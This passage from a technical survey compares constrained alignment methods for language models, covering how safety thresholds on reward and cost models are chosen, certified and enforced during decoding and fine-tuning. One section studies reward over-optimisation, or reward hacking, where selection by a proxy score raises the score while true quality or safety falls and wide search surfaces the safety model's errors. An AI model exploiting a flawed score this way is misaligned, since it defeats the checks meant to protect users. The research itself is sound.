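The excess caution comes from fixing the multiplier. On Beaver, a multiplier of 5 lowered the average safety cost of beam search to −4.21, far below the reference model's −2.89, although no limit required a cost that low. Calibrating the multiplier, as LARA does, would largely avoid this.

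Individual responses can still break the limit under a Lagrangian method, because it normally constrains only the average. Any policy that keeps every response within a budget also keeps the average within it, so the best reward under an average limit is at least as high. In the version of the three-token example where B scores 0.4 on both objectives, and ignoring the KL penalty, suppose the threshold is 0.4 on *average* harmlessness. A policy can then reach an average helpfulness of 0.6 by picking A, which has a harmlessness of zero, 60% of the time and C 40% of the time. If *every* choice must reach 0.4, the best option is B, with a helpfulness of 0.4.

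The Alpaca results were close for a user who cares about average cost. InferenceGuard with the critic and beam search with a multiplier had almost the same average cost, with rewards of 6.81 and 6.58 respectively. With 256 candidates, beam search had a reward of 6.69 and a lower average cost of −1.28, and it still finished sooner than InferenceGuard, in 60 seconds. InferenceGuard's clear advantage was that a larger share of its individual responses stayed within the budget.

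Part of that advantage may come from how the researchers set up the baselines. With a large enough multiplier, best-of-500 picks the response with the lowest cost. If the multiplier applied to the running total that defines safety, this response would be within the budget whenever any of the 500 was, and the safety rate would approach the budget version's 65.7%. Rewards typically vary by about two points, so λ = 10 should be large enough, but the safety rate there was only 54.0%. The baselines probably penalised a different number, such as the cost model's score for the finished response. The average cost in the tables also seems to differ from the running total, since Alpaca's average was 1.33 while more than 70% of its responses had running totals above 10.

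InferenceGuard's penalty n also works much like a multiplier on the *probability* of exceeding the budget. It needs no tuning because any sufficiently large value has the same effect. LARA could constrain this probability too, by scoring each response 1 if it exceeds the budget and 0 otherwise. It would then use binary search to find the multiplier that keeps the share of over-budget responses below, say, 1%.

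## What a threshold on a reward model means

A threshold on a reward model is a number on that particular model's scale. SITAlign held harmlessness above −12, LARA limited the average cost to −4 for one language model and 0.8 for another, and InferenceGuard gave each response a budget of 10. A user is more likely to have a requirement such as "at most one harmful response in a thousand", and needs some way to turn it into a threshold on the model's scale.

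### One threshold, two prompts

Bradley–Terry training uses only the difference between two scores, and annotators normally compare two responses to the same prompt. As *From Approximation to Emergence* points out, adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt therefore doesn't change the predicted preference probabilities, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Training determines the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, but not the scores themselves.

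Suppose two harmlessness models, A and B, score the same four replies to two prompts. Model B's scores are 5 points higher than model A's for replies to the first prompt and 5 points lower for replies to the second.

| Prompt | Reply | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can I stop taking my tablets? | Yes, once you feel better | −15 | −10 |
| Can I stop taking my tablets? | Ask your doctor first | −9 | −4 |
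| Which cleaning products can I mix? | Bleach and ammonia | −15 | −20 |
| Which cleaning products can I mix? | None, to be safe | −9 | −14 |

Both models predict that people will prefer the safer reply 99.8% of the time for each prompt, so no number of same-prompt comparisons can distinguish them. With a threshold of −12, model A accepts the safe reply and rejects the dangerous one for both prompts, while model B accepts both replies about tablets and rejects both about cleaning products. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so its constants are not completely arbitrary, but the training loss does not require them to match.

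SITAlign is fully exposed to this problem because it applies the threshold separately to every prompt. With model B, its multiplier would be zero for the tablets, and no multiplier would be large enough for the cleaning products. LARA is less exposed because, once its multiplier is fixed, the constants don't affect which response to a prompt ranks highest. They only shift every model's average cost by the same amount, so a user can allow for them by setting the budget relative to the reference model's average cost.

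Chittepu and colleagues chose LARA's two budgets roughly in this way, so they do not set a single safety standard. The second language model was allowed much more harm if both models shared a cost model, and the budgets are not comparable if each had its own.

A threshold on the difference between two responses' scores avoids the problem, because the constant cancels. For example, each response could be compared with a standard refusal of the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would judge a response that scores two points below the refusal to be the more harmless one about 12% of the time, whatever the prompt. The margin over the reference model that Huang and colleagues used in fine-tuning has the same advantage.

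Another option is to include comparisons between responses to different prompts in the training data. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory allows this. The paper argues for such comparisons because the responses differ more in quality on average, which makes annotation more accurate. Mixing prompts would also make scores comparable across prompts, leaving a single unknown constant for the whole model.

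### How labels give zero a meaning

The cost model in Safe RLHF removes even that last constant. Besides ranking two responses by harm, Dai and colleagues had annotators label each one as harmful or harmless. A response counted as harmless only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. If y_w is the more harmful response of a pair and y_l the less harmful one, the training loss is

−log σ( c(y_w) − c(y_l) ) − log σ( s_w·c(y_w) ) − log σ( s_l·c(y_l) )

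where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u), and s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other two compare each response with an imaginary one that lies on the border between harmful and harmless and has a cost of zero.

These two terms penalise adding the same constant to every cost. With costs of 3 for a harmful response and −3 for a harmless one, the two terms add up to 0.10. Adding 5 to both costs raises that sum to 2.13 and leaves the first term unchanged.

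A cost of zero is still not a safe level. If the loss consisted only of the label terms, σ(c) would estimate the probability that an annotator calls the response harmful, which is 50% at a cost of zero and 1.8% at −4. The ranking term makes this interpretation only approximate. Dai and colleagues also allow for a margin d, which requires the average cost to be at most −d.

On test data, the sign of the cost matched the human label for 95.62% of responses in the first round of Safe RLHF, but for only about 85% in the next two. The later rounds included prompts researchers wrote to provoke harmful answers, which were probably harder to classify.

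*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the ranking term can push a harmless response's cost above zero just because annotators compared it with an even safer one, and gives an example with a cost of 0.80. The ranking term does raise such costs, but if the safer response has a negative cost b, the loss is lowest when the other harmless response has cost b/2, which is also negative. One misplaced response is unsurprising, since the model misclassifies about one in seven.

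The paper's alternative is a cost model trained on the labels without rankings. Dai and colleagues tried a similar approach, using a safety classifier's output as the cost, and found it much less effective at making the language model harmless. Rankings seem to help steer the language model, though labels are still needed to set the limit.

LARA's cost model has no label terms, so a cost of zero has no fixed meaning. The same is true of the cost model in HC-RLHF, the training method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. That paper still counts a response as harmful if its cost is above zero, and on that basis reports that 97% to 99% of its models' responses are safe.

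### The evidence for −12

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* gives some evidence for SITAlign's threshold. Chehade and colleagues generated responses to PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts with Zephyr-7B-β and scored them with a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. The scores ranged from −36 to 0. They divided this range into six equal bins, put 20 responses in each, and had GPT-4 judge whether each response was harmless. The share judged harmless rose with the score and was over 90% for responses scoring −12 or above.

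This supports the claim that the score carries information about harm, at least as measured by GPT-4. It also suggests that raising a score already near the top brings little further benefit. But it is a weak basis for a safety limit, for several reasons.

If 10% of responses above the threshold are harmful, a million such responses still include 100,000 harmful ones. The share is also uncertain because the two bins above −12 contain only 40 responses. If 37 of them were harmless, the true share of harmless responses could be anywhere from about 80% to 97%.

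The experiment also evaluated individual responses that scored above −12, whereas SITAlign only keeps the *expected* score at or above −12. When the constraint binds, many responses will score below −12, where GPT-4 found more harm. The bins also mix prompts, so even if 90% of responses across all prompts are harmless, −12 could be far too low for a particular dangerous prompt.

GPT-4 may misjudge harm as well. *ProbGuard* (2026) compared three language models as safety judges on PKU data. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, had an F1 score of 0.833, where 1 would mean no missed harm and no false alarms. All three flagged harmless responses far more often than the paper's own labelling method, which flagged 5.8% of them. If GPT-4 has the same tendency, the responses above −12 were safer than it judged them to be. But Chittepu and colleagues found that a related judge, GPT-4o-mini, barely distinguished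 harmlessness from helpfulness, which could distort the result in either direction.

Chehade and colleagues write that finding a threshold is "not particularly challenging in practice" and recommend using GPT-4 win rates or human feedback. They used GPT-4 both to choose the threshold and to evaluate the results, so neither step can reveal GPT-4's mistakes.

### When the score rises and quality falls

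Even a well-chosen threshold may stop working once a decoder selects responses by their scores. In reward over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure gets worse. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the standard way to study this, which Gao and colleagues introduced. Researchers train a smaller reward model on labels from a large "gold" reward model, which stands in for human annotators. They then optimise the smaller model's score and track the gold score. Over-optimisation persisted in these tests, though larger reward models and more training data reduced it.

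The problem also occurs without fine-tuning. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-N suffers from it when N is large. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the effect on reasoning problems, where anyone can check the answer. They drew up to 512 answers per problem from a three-billion-parameter Llama model and used a reward model to pick one. Each cell shows the accuracy at the best N, then at N = 512.

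| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BBH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty lowers the scores of unusual answers. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and it makes larger errors on answers unlike those. Yu and colleagues subtract this error from the reward because they expect the reward model to be least reliable on unfamiliar text. The penalty worked, but the last row also shows that ignoring the reward altogether did better than relying on it alone. This reward model was evidently a poor guide to correctness, so a harmlessness model might mislead a decoder less.

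*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests steering on programs that control robots. This experiment comes closer to the constrained setting because its scores combined safety with task success. With 75 candidates and errors in the robot's assumed dynamics, picking the candidate with the top score completed the task safely in 48.7% of trials and led to safety violations in 7.8%. Choosing a candidate at random, with better odds for higher scores, improved these figures to 53.0% and 5.2%. The gains were similar with a different error in the dynamics. The best amount of randomness varied with the type of error and the measure, so a user would have to tune it.

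The evidence that steering too strongly does harm is less direct for token-by-token decoding. Responses lost helpfulness in LARA's token-level tests, and ARGS gave very short answers in InferenceGuard's tests. Both may be examples of this harm, but LARA's tests used a single steering strength, so they do not show how strong steering must be before it does harm.

### Whether stopping at the threshold helps

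*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* ends by suggesting that thresholds might reduce over-optimisation, but leaves the question to future research. An example shows why they might help. Suppose harmlessness scores are normally distributed with a mean of −15 and a variance of 9, of which 6 comes from real differences in harmlessness and 3 from independent scoring errors. Tilting raises the average of each part in proportion to its variance, so when the average score reaches −12, only 2 of the 3 points gained are real. Pushing the average to −6 would add 9 points, 3 of them error. Stopping at −12 limits the error to 1 point, but the true average is then −13, which misses the threshold.

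But the decoder still maximises the primary score, which can undo the benefit. Suppose that, for some dangerous prompt, 10% of the reference model's responses are detailed harmful instructions, and the helpfulness model ranks these above all others. The harmlessness model passes every harmless response but mistakenly passes 5% of the harmful ones. In a random sample, fewer than one in 180 of the responses that pass are harmful, so a check like the score-bin experiment would give excellent results.

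If the decoder draws N responses and keeps the most helpful one that passes, it will pick a harmful response whenever the harmlessness model has wrongly passed one that is more helpful than the others that pass.

| N | Harmful without a threshold | Harmful with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 88% | 9.5% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 39% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 92% |

The threshold prevents most of the harm at N = 20 but hardly any at N = 500. Searching more widely for a helpful response finds more of the harmlessness model's mistakes, even though nothing pushes the harmlessness score beyond its threshold. Real helpfulness scores will not separate harmful responses from the rest so cleanly, but a constraint is needed only because some conflict of this kind exists.

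A user could also limit the primary score. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a fine-tuning method that does this, introduced by Moskovitz and colleagues in 2023. Researchers first train a model to maximise the reward without a KL penalty and compare its reward with a gold score to find where the two diverge. They then train a new model only up to that reward, using a Lagrange multiplier to hold it there. The multiplier can be negative, so it can push the reward back down if the reward overshoots.

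A decoder that used such a target for helpfulness would favor the wrongly passed responses in the example less strongly. However, finding the target requires gold scores, and a new reward model would need a new target.

### Choosing the number

The most direct way to choose a threshold is to have people label a sample of responses and see how the share of harmful ones changes with the score. The score can then be read more like a probability. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) calls a reward model calibrated when its scores can be read that way, and notes that features such as length and style distort many reward models.

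A user needs many labelled responses to show that harmful responses above a threshold are rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are harmful, the user needs 299 labelled responses from above the threshold, all of them harmless. If all 40 responses in SITAlign's top two bins had been harmless, the 95% upper limit on the harmful share would have been about 7%.

HC-RLHF takes the threshold as given and tests whether a model meets it. It sets aside some prompts, scores one response to each, and calculates an upper confidence limit for the average cost. If this limit exceeds the threshold, the algorithm returns no model. Training aims for a stricter threshold, so the model is more likely to pass. In 30 runs with an allowed failure rate of 10%, the algorithm never returned a model that exceeded the threshold. Every model passed the test, though, so the runs did not show whether the test rejects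 models that exceed it.

In another experiment with one run per budget, HC-RLHF met all five budgets from 0 to −12, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12.

The same test would work for a steered decoder with little loss of precision. With 4,000 reserved prompts and a standard deviation of 3, the decoder would pass if its average cost were at least about 0.06 below the budget. The guarantee holds only if future prompts resemble the reserved ones, which they won't if users learn to rephrase harmful requests. It also covers only the cost model's scores, so a decoder could pass and still cause too much real harm if the budget is set too high.

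Conformal methods go from a tolerated error rate to a threshold by using labelled examples. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) releases an output only if its score reaches a threshold, and chooses that threshold as follows:

1. Start with the strictest threshold and calculate the error rate among the labelled outputs that reach it.
2. Add a safety margin of √( log(2/δ)/(2n) ), where n is the number of those outputs and δ is the accepted chance of a wrong guarantee.
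3. If the total is within the tolerated rate, try the next lower threshold. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

The paper applies this procedure to tasks such as question answering, but it would also work with harm labels. With δ = 0.05 and 3 harmful responses among SITAlign's top 40, the total would be 29%, so we could not certify a harm rate below that from these data. Certifying a rate of 5% would take at least 738 responses, none of them harmful. Certifying 1% would take about 18,400, compared with 299 by the exact calculation above, so a tighter margin would greatly reduce the labelling needed.

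*Conf-Gen* (2026) uses a simpler rule. To achieve a success rate of γ, it picks the lowest setting whose success rate on n calibration examples is at least γ·(n+1)/n. A target of 99% therefore needs at least 99 examples, and with exactly 99, all of them must succeed.

These guarantees hold on average over prompts, so a threshold can meet one and still be too lax for some prompts. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) predicts, for each prompt, a number of responses that a user can draw before an unsafe one appears, and aims for this prediction to hold 90% of the time. A low number could mark a prompt that needs a stricter threshold or a smaller N.

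The labelled responses also have to come from the decoder that will run. In the example above, the threshold could easily be certified on randomly sampled responses, even though best-of-500 would produce harmful ones 92% of the time. Generating and labelling new responses for every candidate threshold takes a lot of work. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead reweights existing samples to estimate the steered model's error rate, much as LARA reweights stored responses to find its multiplier.

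In tests on biographies and mathematics, this kept factual accuracy close to the chosen level, and the text was more useful than text filtered after generation. The estimate becomes unreliable when the original model rarely produces responses that meet the threshold. A user with a strict limit would then have to sample from the steered decoder and collect new labels.

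## What is guaranteed: one token, one response or an average

After choosing a threshold, a user still has to decide what it applies to. SITAlign applies it to the expected score at each token, LARA to the average over prompts and responses, and InferenceGuard to every single response. The difference can be large. On SITAlign's harmlessness scale, which runs from about −36 to 0, a policy could average −12 by scoring −36 on a third of its responses and 0 on the rest.

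### Four levels, from strict to loose

Let V_i(s) again be the expected final score i of a partial response s, or prefix, but now assume that the policy actually running writes the rest. A threshold b_i can then apply at four levels:

- every response: r_i(x,y) ≥ b_i for each response the policy can produce
- every prefix: V_i(s) ≥ b_i for each partial response the policy can reach
- every prompt: V_i(x) ≥ b_i for each prompt x
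- the average: E_x[V_i(x)] ≥ b_i

Each level implies the next, because an average of numbers that are all at least b_i is itself at least b_i.

SITAlign requires E_π[Q_i(s,z)] ≥ b_i at every prefix s. If Q_i is the action value of the policy being run, its average over the next token is V_i(s), so this constraint is the every-prefix level. At the first token, the prefix is just the prompt, so the constraint already requires the expected score of the whole response to be at least b_i. Each later constraint makes the requirement stricter.

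V_i(s) is the average of V_i over the prefixes one token longer. If V_i(x) equals b_i exactly, a first token can lead to a value above b_i only if another leads to a value below it. A policy that satisfies all the constraints must therefore have an expected score above b_i at the first token, or keep it at exactly b_i until the last one.

None of the implications holds in reverse. In the earlier comparison of two states, a fixed multiplier of 1 met a threshold of 0.5 on average, but one of the states reached only 0.35. A policy can also meet a threshold of 0.5 at every prefix and still produce responses that fall below it, if its last token leads to a score of 0 or 1 with equal probability.

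LARA could apply its thresholds to each prompt, rather than to the average over prompts, with little extra computation. Best-of-20 already draws 20 responses to the user's prompt, so LARA could repeat the binary search on those 20 alone, though an estimate from so few responses would be noisy.

### Values from another model

In practice, SITAlign estimates values from rollouts of a tuned baseline model rather than from the policy it runs. The constraint at the first token therefore applies to the expected score of responses in which the decoder chooses the first token and the baseline generates the rest. In actual responses the decoder chooses every token, so their expected score can be higher or lower.

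Imposing the constraint at every prefix doesn't fix this. Suppose that at every position the decoder is equally likely to end the response, with a final score of 0, or to add a token after which the baseline would finish with a score of 1. The expected score is 0.5 at every position, so a threshold of 0.5 holds throughout. But half of the responses end at the first position, half of the rest at the second, and so on. After ten positions, fewer than one in 1,000 responses is unfinished, and all the others have scored 0.

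*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* states the problem in terms of the best achievable value. This leads to the same result, because a completion with a score of 1 exists at every position and the decoder keeps postponing it.

Responses of equal length would prevent this. At the last token, the baseline has nothing left to generate, so Q_i is the true score. A policy that meets the threshold at every last token therefore also meets it on average. But optimistic values earlier in the text make the decoder more likely to reach a last token where it can't meet the threshold.

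Best achievable values are more useful as a filter on individual tokens. Suppose the decoder never writes a token whose best achievable score is below b_i. Every permitted token then has at least one completion that reaches the threshold, and the next token of that completion is also permitted. The decoder therefore never runs out of permitted tokens, and every finished response is guaranteed to score at least b_i, without a multiplier.

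Nobody can compute the best achievable score exactly, but a single rollout that reaches the threshold proves that a passing completion exists. A program can store that rollout and return it if the final response fails. SITAlign generates rollouts from the first token onwards, so whenever one of them passes, it could guarantee a passing response with almost no extra computation.

### A coin toss at the first token

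Solving each token's problem separately can go wrong. Suppose the reference model starts a response with A or B with equal probability. Every ending scores 1 for harmlessness after A and 0 after B. All responses are equally helpful, and the threshold is 0.5.

At the first token, the expected score is exactly 0.5, so the multiplier is zero and the policy equals the reference model. The threshold holds for the prompt and on average, but half the responses score 0.

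After B, every candidate token has Q_2 = 0, so no multiplier changes the distribution and a search would run to the end of its range. SITAlign's formula would divide by the average of Q_2², which is zero here.

The failure is easier to miss when the scores are on a different scale. If every candidate scored −20 and the threshold were −12, the formula would return 8/400 = 0.02. That multiplier looks ordinary but has no effect on the text.

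A constraint on every prefix would rule out B, because V_2 is 0 after it. SITAlign's first step requires only that the average of V_2 over A and B reach 0.5, so it can sample B. If it does, the threshold can't be met at the next token.

Raising the threshold makes B rarer. The table shows the cost as the KL divergence from the reference model.

| Requirement at the first token | Multiplier | Responses that fail | KL divergence |
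|---|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Average of at least 0.9 | 2.20 | 10% | 0.368 |
| Average of at least 0.99 | 4.60 | 1% | 0.637 |
| B forbidden | none finite | 0% | 0.693 |

Forbidding B lowers the objective only slightly more than limiting it to 1% does, even though no finite multiplier can forbid it. More generally, for a given prompt, let P be the share of responses that pass under the unconstrained optimum π_r. The best policy that produces only passing responses is π_r restricted to those responses and rescaled. Its normalising constant is P times that of π_r, so the objective falls by β·log(1/P).

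In the three-token example, allowing only token C lowers the objective by ln(1/0.097) ≈ 2.33, from 0.720 to −1.609. If 99% of responses pass, the drop is only about 0.01·β. A limit on every response therefore lowers the objective only slightly when failures are rare, as long as a program can recognise them.

### What a decoder can do in a dead end

When no continuation can meet the threshold, a decoder can relax the threshold, backtrack or refuse to answer. SITAlign's published algorithm has no step for this case.

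Suppose a Lagrangian method relaxes the threshold by letting the policy miss it by ξ ≥ 0 points, with a penalty of M per point. The Lagrangian then contains the terms −M·ξ + λ·ξ, which would grow without limit as ξ increases if λ were above M. The relaxed problem is therefore the original one with the multiplier λ capped at M.

With the multiplier capped at M = 5, the three-token solution for a threshold of 0.5 stays the same, because its multiplier is 1.916. A threshold of 0.9 would need a multiplier of about 5.3, so the expected score under the cap is 0.882. After B in the coin-toss example, the cap stops the search, and the text continues as if there were no constraint.

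MUCOCO and InferenceGuard also relax their limits, since both carry on with a failing text if they find nothing better.

A decoder that commits to one token at a time cannot easily undo earlier choices. Ji and colleagues write that such decoders "cannot recover" once the safety budget has run out, and that the budget does not influence their choices until then. They therefore excluded budget versions of ARGS and RE-Control, which edits the model's hidden states, from their comparison.

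InferenceGuard can discard and resample its latest block, and it keeps several partial responses, so the search can continue even if one of them has no safe ending. But if the earlier blocks have ruled out a safe ending for all of them, resampling the latest block won't help. A program can discard text only if the user hasn't seen it yet, so a service that displays each token immediately cannot go back.

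Some methods can refuse before any user sends a prompt. LARA does so when its calibration shows that a budget is infeasible, and HC-RLHF does so by returning no model. The conformal method described earlier can refuse after generation by withholding an output.

For a single response, a program could substitute a standard refusal if the response fails the threshold. The refusal must also pass, which is another reason to set the threshold relative to the refusal's score.

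### Limits on the worst responses

A user can also limit the average loss of the worst responses, which is stricter than limiting the overall average but still allows some failures. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which at level 0.9 is the average loss of the worst 10% of responses. Suppose a failing response in the coin-toss example has a loss of 1 and a passing one has a loss of 0. Limiting CVaR to 0.5 then allows at most 5% of responses to fail, which requires a multiplier of ln 19 ≈ 2.94.

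Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, apply this idea to fine-tuning, because an average can hide rare but severe failures such as leaks of private data. Their method is called RAD, for Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance. Let c_q(π) be the q-quantile of the cost, meaning that a share q of the policy's responses cost no more than this. RAD maximises the usual KL-penalised reward subject to

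∫ w(q)·max{ 0, c_q(π_ref) − c_q(π) } dq ≥ κ

where q runs from 0 to 1 and the weights w(q) integrate to one. Uniform weights treat all quantiles alike. CVaR at level 0.9 corresponds to a weight of 10 on the worst tenth and zero elsewhere.

The "dominance" in the name means that the tuned model's cost is no higher than the reference model's at any quantile. The constraint does not enforce this, because it adds up the decreases in cost across quantiles and ignores the increases. Suppose every response from the reference model has a cost of 0, while nine in ten responses from the tuned model have a cost of −12 and the rest have a cost of 100. With uniform weights, the left-hand side is 0.9·12 = 10.8, which meets the threshold of κ = 10 used in the experiments. But the average cost has fallen by only 0.8, and one response in ten is far worse.

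Chittepu and colleagues prove that the weighted risk falls by at least κ − D, where D is the weighted total of the increases. The full reduction of κ is therefore guaranteed only if D is zero. They report that D typically approaches zero as training converges, but the constraint does not require this. With uniform weights, RAD's constraint is weaker than an ordinary limit on the average cost. Any policy whose average cost is κ below the reference model's satisfies it, but a policy can also satisfy it with a higher average cost than that.

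The tuned model in the example would fail a constraint that uses CVaR weights, because the average cost of its worst tenth of responses rose. CVaR still averages within that tenth, so a decrease for the other 9% could offset a large increase for the worst 1% of responses.

The experiments fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B with seven sets of weights, three times each, and compared the results with Safe RLHF. All training runs used the same reward and cost models, trained on BeaverTails. The second column of the table shows the share of test responses that the cost model judged safe. The others compare responses to HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. They show how often GPT-4o-mini judged a RAD model's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's, equally harmful or more harmful.

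| Weights on the quantiles | Judged safe | Less harmful | Tie | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, for comparison | 93% | – | – | – |
| Uniform | 92% | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| One quantile only (VaR) | 88% | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% |
| Rising linearly | 94% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 28.9% |
| Wang | 96% | 24.7% | 49.7% | 25.5% |
| Power | 96% | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |
| Exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |
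| CVaR | 97% | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |

The paper describes the RAD models as consistently safer than Safe RLHF, but the uniform and VaR versions had lower safety rates than Safe RLHF. The power version has the clearest advantage on HarmBench, because its results varied by only two or three points between runs. CVaR's rates varied by about seven points, so its lead there could be chance. The reward model also scored the CVaR, VaR and linear versions as less helpful than Safe RLHF, and the other four as about equal to it.

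On the BeaverTails prompts, CVaR weights lowered the cost of the worst responses compared with Safe RLHF, as intended, but raised the average cost. None of these figures measures very rare failures, such as one severe response in 10,000. Weighting could help with such a response only if the cost model recognised it.

A decoder could limit CVaR without any training. By a standard formula, CVaR at level 0.9 is the smallest value, over all numbers t, of

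t + 10·E[ max{0, c − t} ].

For a fixed t, this is an average, so LARA's binary search would work with the cost 10·max{0, c − t} and the budget τ − t, and one could repeat the search for several values of t. The multiplier would penalise only responses whose cost exceeds t. Calibration would need more samples, because only the most harmful responses affect the result.

### Bounds for trained models

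*Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem for fine-tuning that bounds both the loss in the objective and the constraint violation. The decoding methods have no such theorem. The constraint applies to an average over prompts, where secondary score i has to exceed the reference model's by at least b_i.

CAID (Constrained Alignment via Iterative Dualization) extends the one-shot method of Huang and colleagues, which fixes the multipliers before training. CAID trains the model for the combined score, measures how far its responses are from the thresholds, uses that gap to adjust the multipliers, and trains again.

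The theoretical difficulty is that a network may be unable to represent the tilted distribution exactly. The analysis describes this with a parametrisation gap ν. For any policy, some setting of the network's weights must come within ν of it at every prompt, both in the sum of absolute differences between the probabilities and in the KL divergence from the reference model. The theorem also assumes that

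- the primary score and the margins above the thresholds never exceed M in absolute value,
- some setting of the weights clears every threshold by more than M·ν, and a policy exists that exceeds the thresholds and the margins reached by the solutions under comparison,
- the secondary scores are not redundant, so that the dual function is strictly convex,
- the curvature of the dual function is at least μ > 0 near the optimal multipliers λ*, in a region that also contains the best multipliers for the network.

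Let L be the largest curvature of the dual function, and let

G = ( M + β + M·Σ_i λ_i* )·ν.

For a model trained once with the multipliers λ*, each average secondary score is within √(2·L·G) of its value under the exact solution π*. Since π* meets every threshold, the trained model misses any threshold by at most this amount. For CAID's multipliers, the bound is 2·√( (L + L²/μ)·G ), where G is computed with the network's own best multipliers. If the multipliers are the same size in both cases, this bound is at least twice the first.

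The error in the objective is also bounded by a term proportional to √ν plus a smaller term proportional to ν. The printed bound for the one-shot model is √(2·L·G) + G. Its first term should probably be multiplied by the sum of the multipliers, as in CAID's bound, because a shortfall changes the Lagrangian by the size of the shortfall times the multiplier.

G limits the Lagrangian gap, and with one constraint L is at most R_i²/(4β), where R_i is the range of the secondary score. Substituting this limit on L gives a constraint bound of R_i·√( G/(2β) ), the same expression as the bound for a single token.

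The bound is small only if ν is tiny. Suppose M = 20, the secondary score has a range of 40 points, β = 0.1 and the multiplier is 1. With ν = 0.001, the violation could be almost 18 points. To guarantee a violation of at most one point, ν would have to be about 0.000003.

Zhang and colleagues consider a small ν reasonable because very large networks can approximate any function, and because tuned models stay close to the reference model. But the assumption covers every possible policy, including one that pairs each of a trillion prompts with an arbitrary response. A network with seven billion 16-bit parameters holds about 10¹¹ bits, too few to store all those responses. The one-shot constraint bound requires only that the network come close to the tilted policy for λ*.

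In the experiments, CAID came closer to the safety thresholds than the one-shot method did, despite having a weaker bound. The researchers fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Alpaca model on PKU-SafeRLHF with seven safety thresholds, from 3 to 9 points above the reference model. CAID's search started from the one-shot multiplier, and each adjustment used 600 prompts with 64 responses each. Its measured improvements were close to all seven thresholds. The one-shot models fell short of the low thresholds and exceeded the high ones, and they were less helpful at the same level of safety.

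This result is less favourable to one-shot training than the close match Huang and colleagues reported. At a threshold of 5, CAID also produced fewer responses with safety scores below −20, although the constraint applies only to the average.

A second experiment, on a Llama 2 model, tested 14 combinations of thresholds for harmlessness and humour. The measured scores were mostly close to both thresholds. The gain in helpfulness shrank from 1.11 points when both thresholds were 0.2 to −0.02 when both were 1.

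These results also show roughly how much helpfulness falls as each threshold rises. Raising the humour threshold from 0.30 to 1.20, with harmlessness at 0.30, lowered helpfulness by 0.15 points, or about 0.17 for each point added to the threshold. Raising the harmlessness threshold from 0.30 to 0.65, with humour almost unchanged, lowered it by 0.34 points, or about 1 for each point added. The same reward models guided the training and scored the results, so these figures measure how well CAID performed according to those models.

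Related work on training leaves other gaps. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) also bounds the suboptimality and the violation, but leaves parameterised networks to future research because the problem may no longer be convex. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses the tendency of the model and the multipliers to oscillate around the solution. Developers normally deploy the last model, so convergence of the average over all training steps is little help to them.

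Decoding has no parametrisation gap, because reweighting can in principle produce any distribution over the responses that the reference model can write. Its errors come from estimated action values, approximate multipliers and limited sampling. A bound on the Lagrangian gap these errors cause over complete responses would limit the violation in the same way as G does for a trained model.

### The guarantees side by side

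In the table, ε is LARA's calibration error and D is the sum of the increases that RAD's constraint does not count. "Primal-dual decoding" is the method for diffusion models that keeps a running count.

| Method | Where the constraint applies | Proved about the objective | Proved about violations | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SITAlign | Each token, using a baseline model's values | A bound on the Lagrangian gap, which fails in a one-token example | Nothing | Known multipliers and a baseline tuned for the combined reward |
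| LARA | Average over prompts and responses | The exact tilt is optimal for its multiplier | The exact tilt exceeds the budget by at most ε | Bounded scores, and calibration prompts that resemble users' prompts |
| InferenceGuard | Every response | Highest expected reward among policies that always stay within budget | No violations, with probability one | An exact optimal policy with finite expected cost |
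| Primal-dual decoding | Average over texts | A regret bound too large to be useful | A bound on the expected shortfall | A token with a large contribution is always available |
| CAID (fine-tuning) | Average over prompts, relative to the reference model | Error proportional to √ν | Error proportional to √ν | A network that can closely approximate any policy |
| RAD (fine-tuning) | Quantiles of the cost, relative to the reference model | Nothing | Weighted risk falls by at least κ − D | Training satisfies the constraint |
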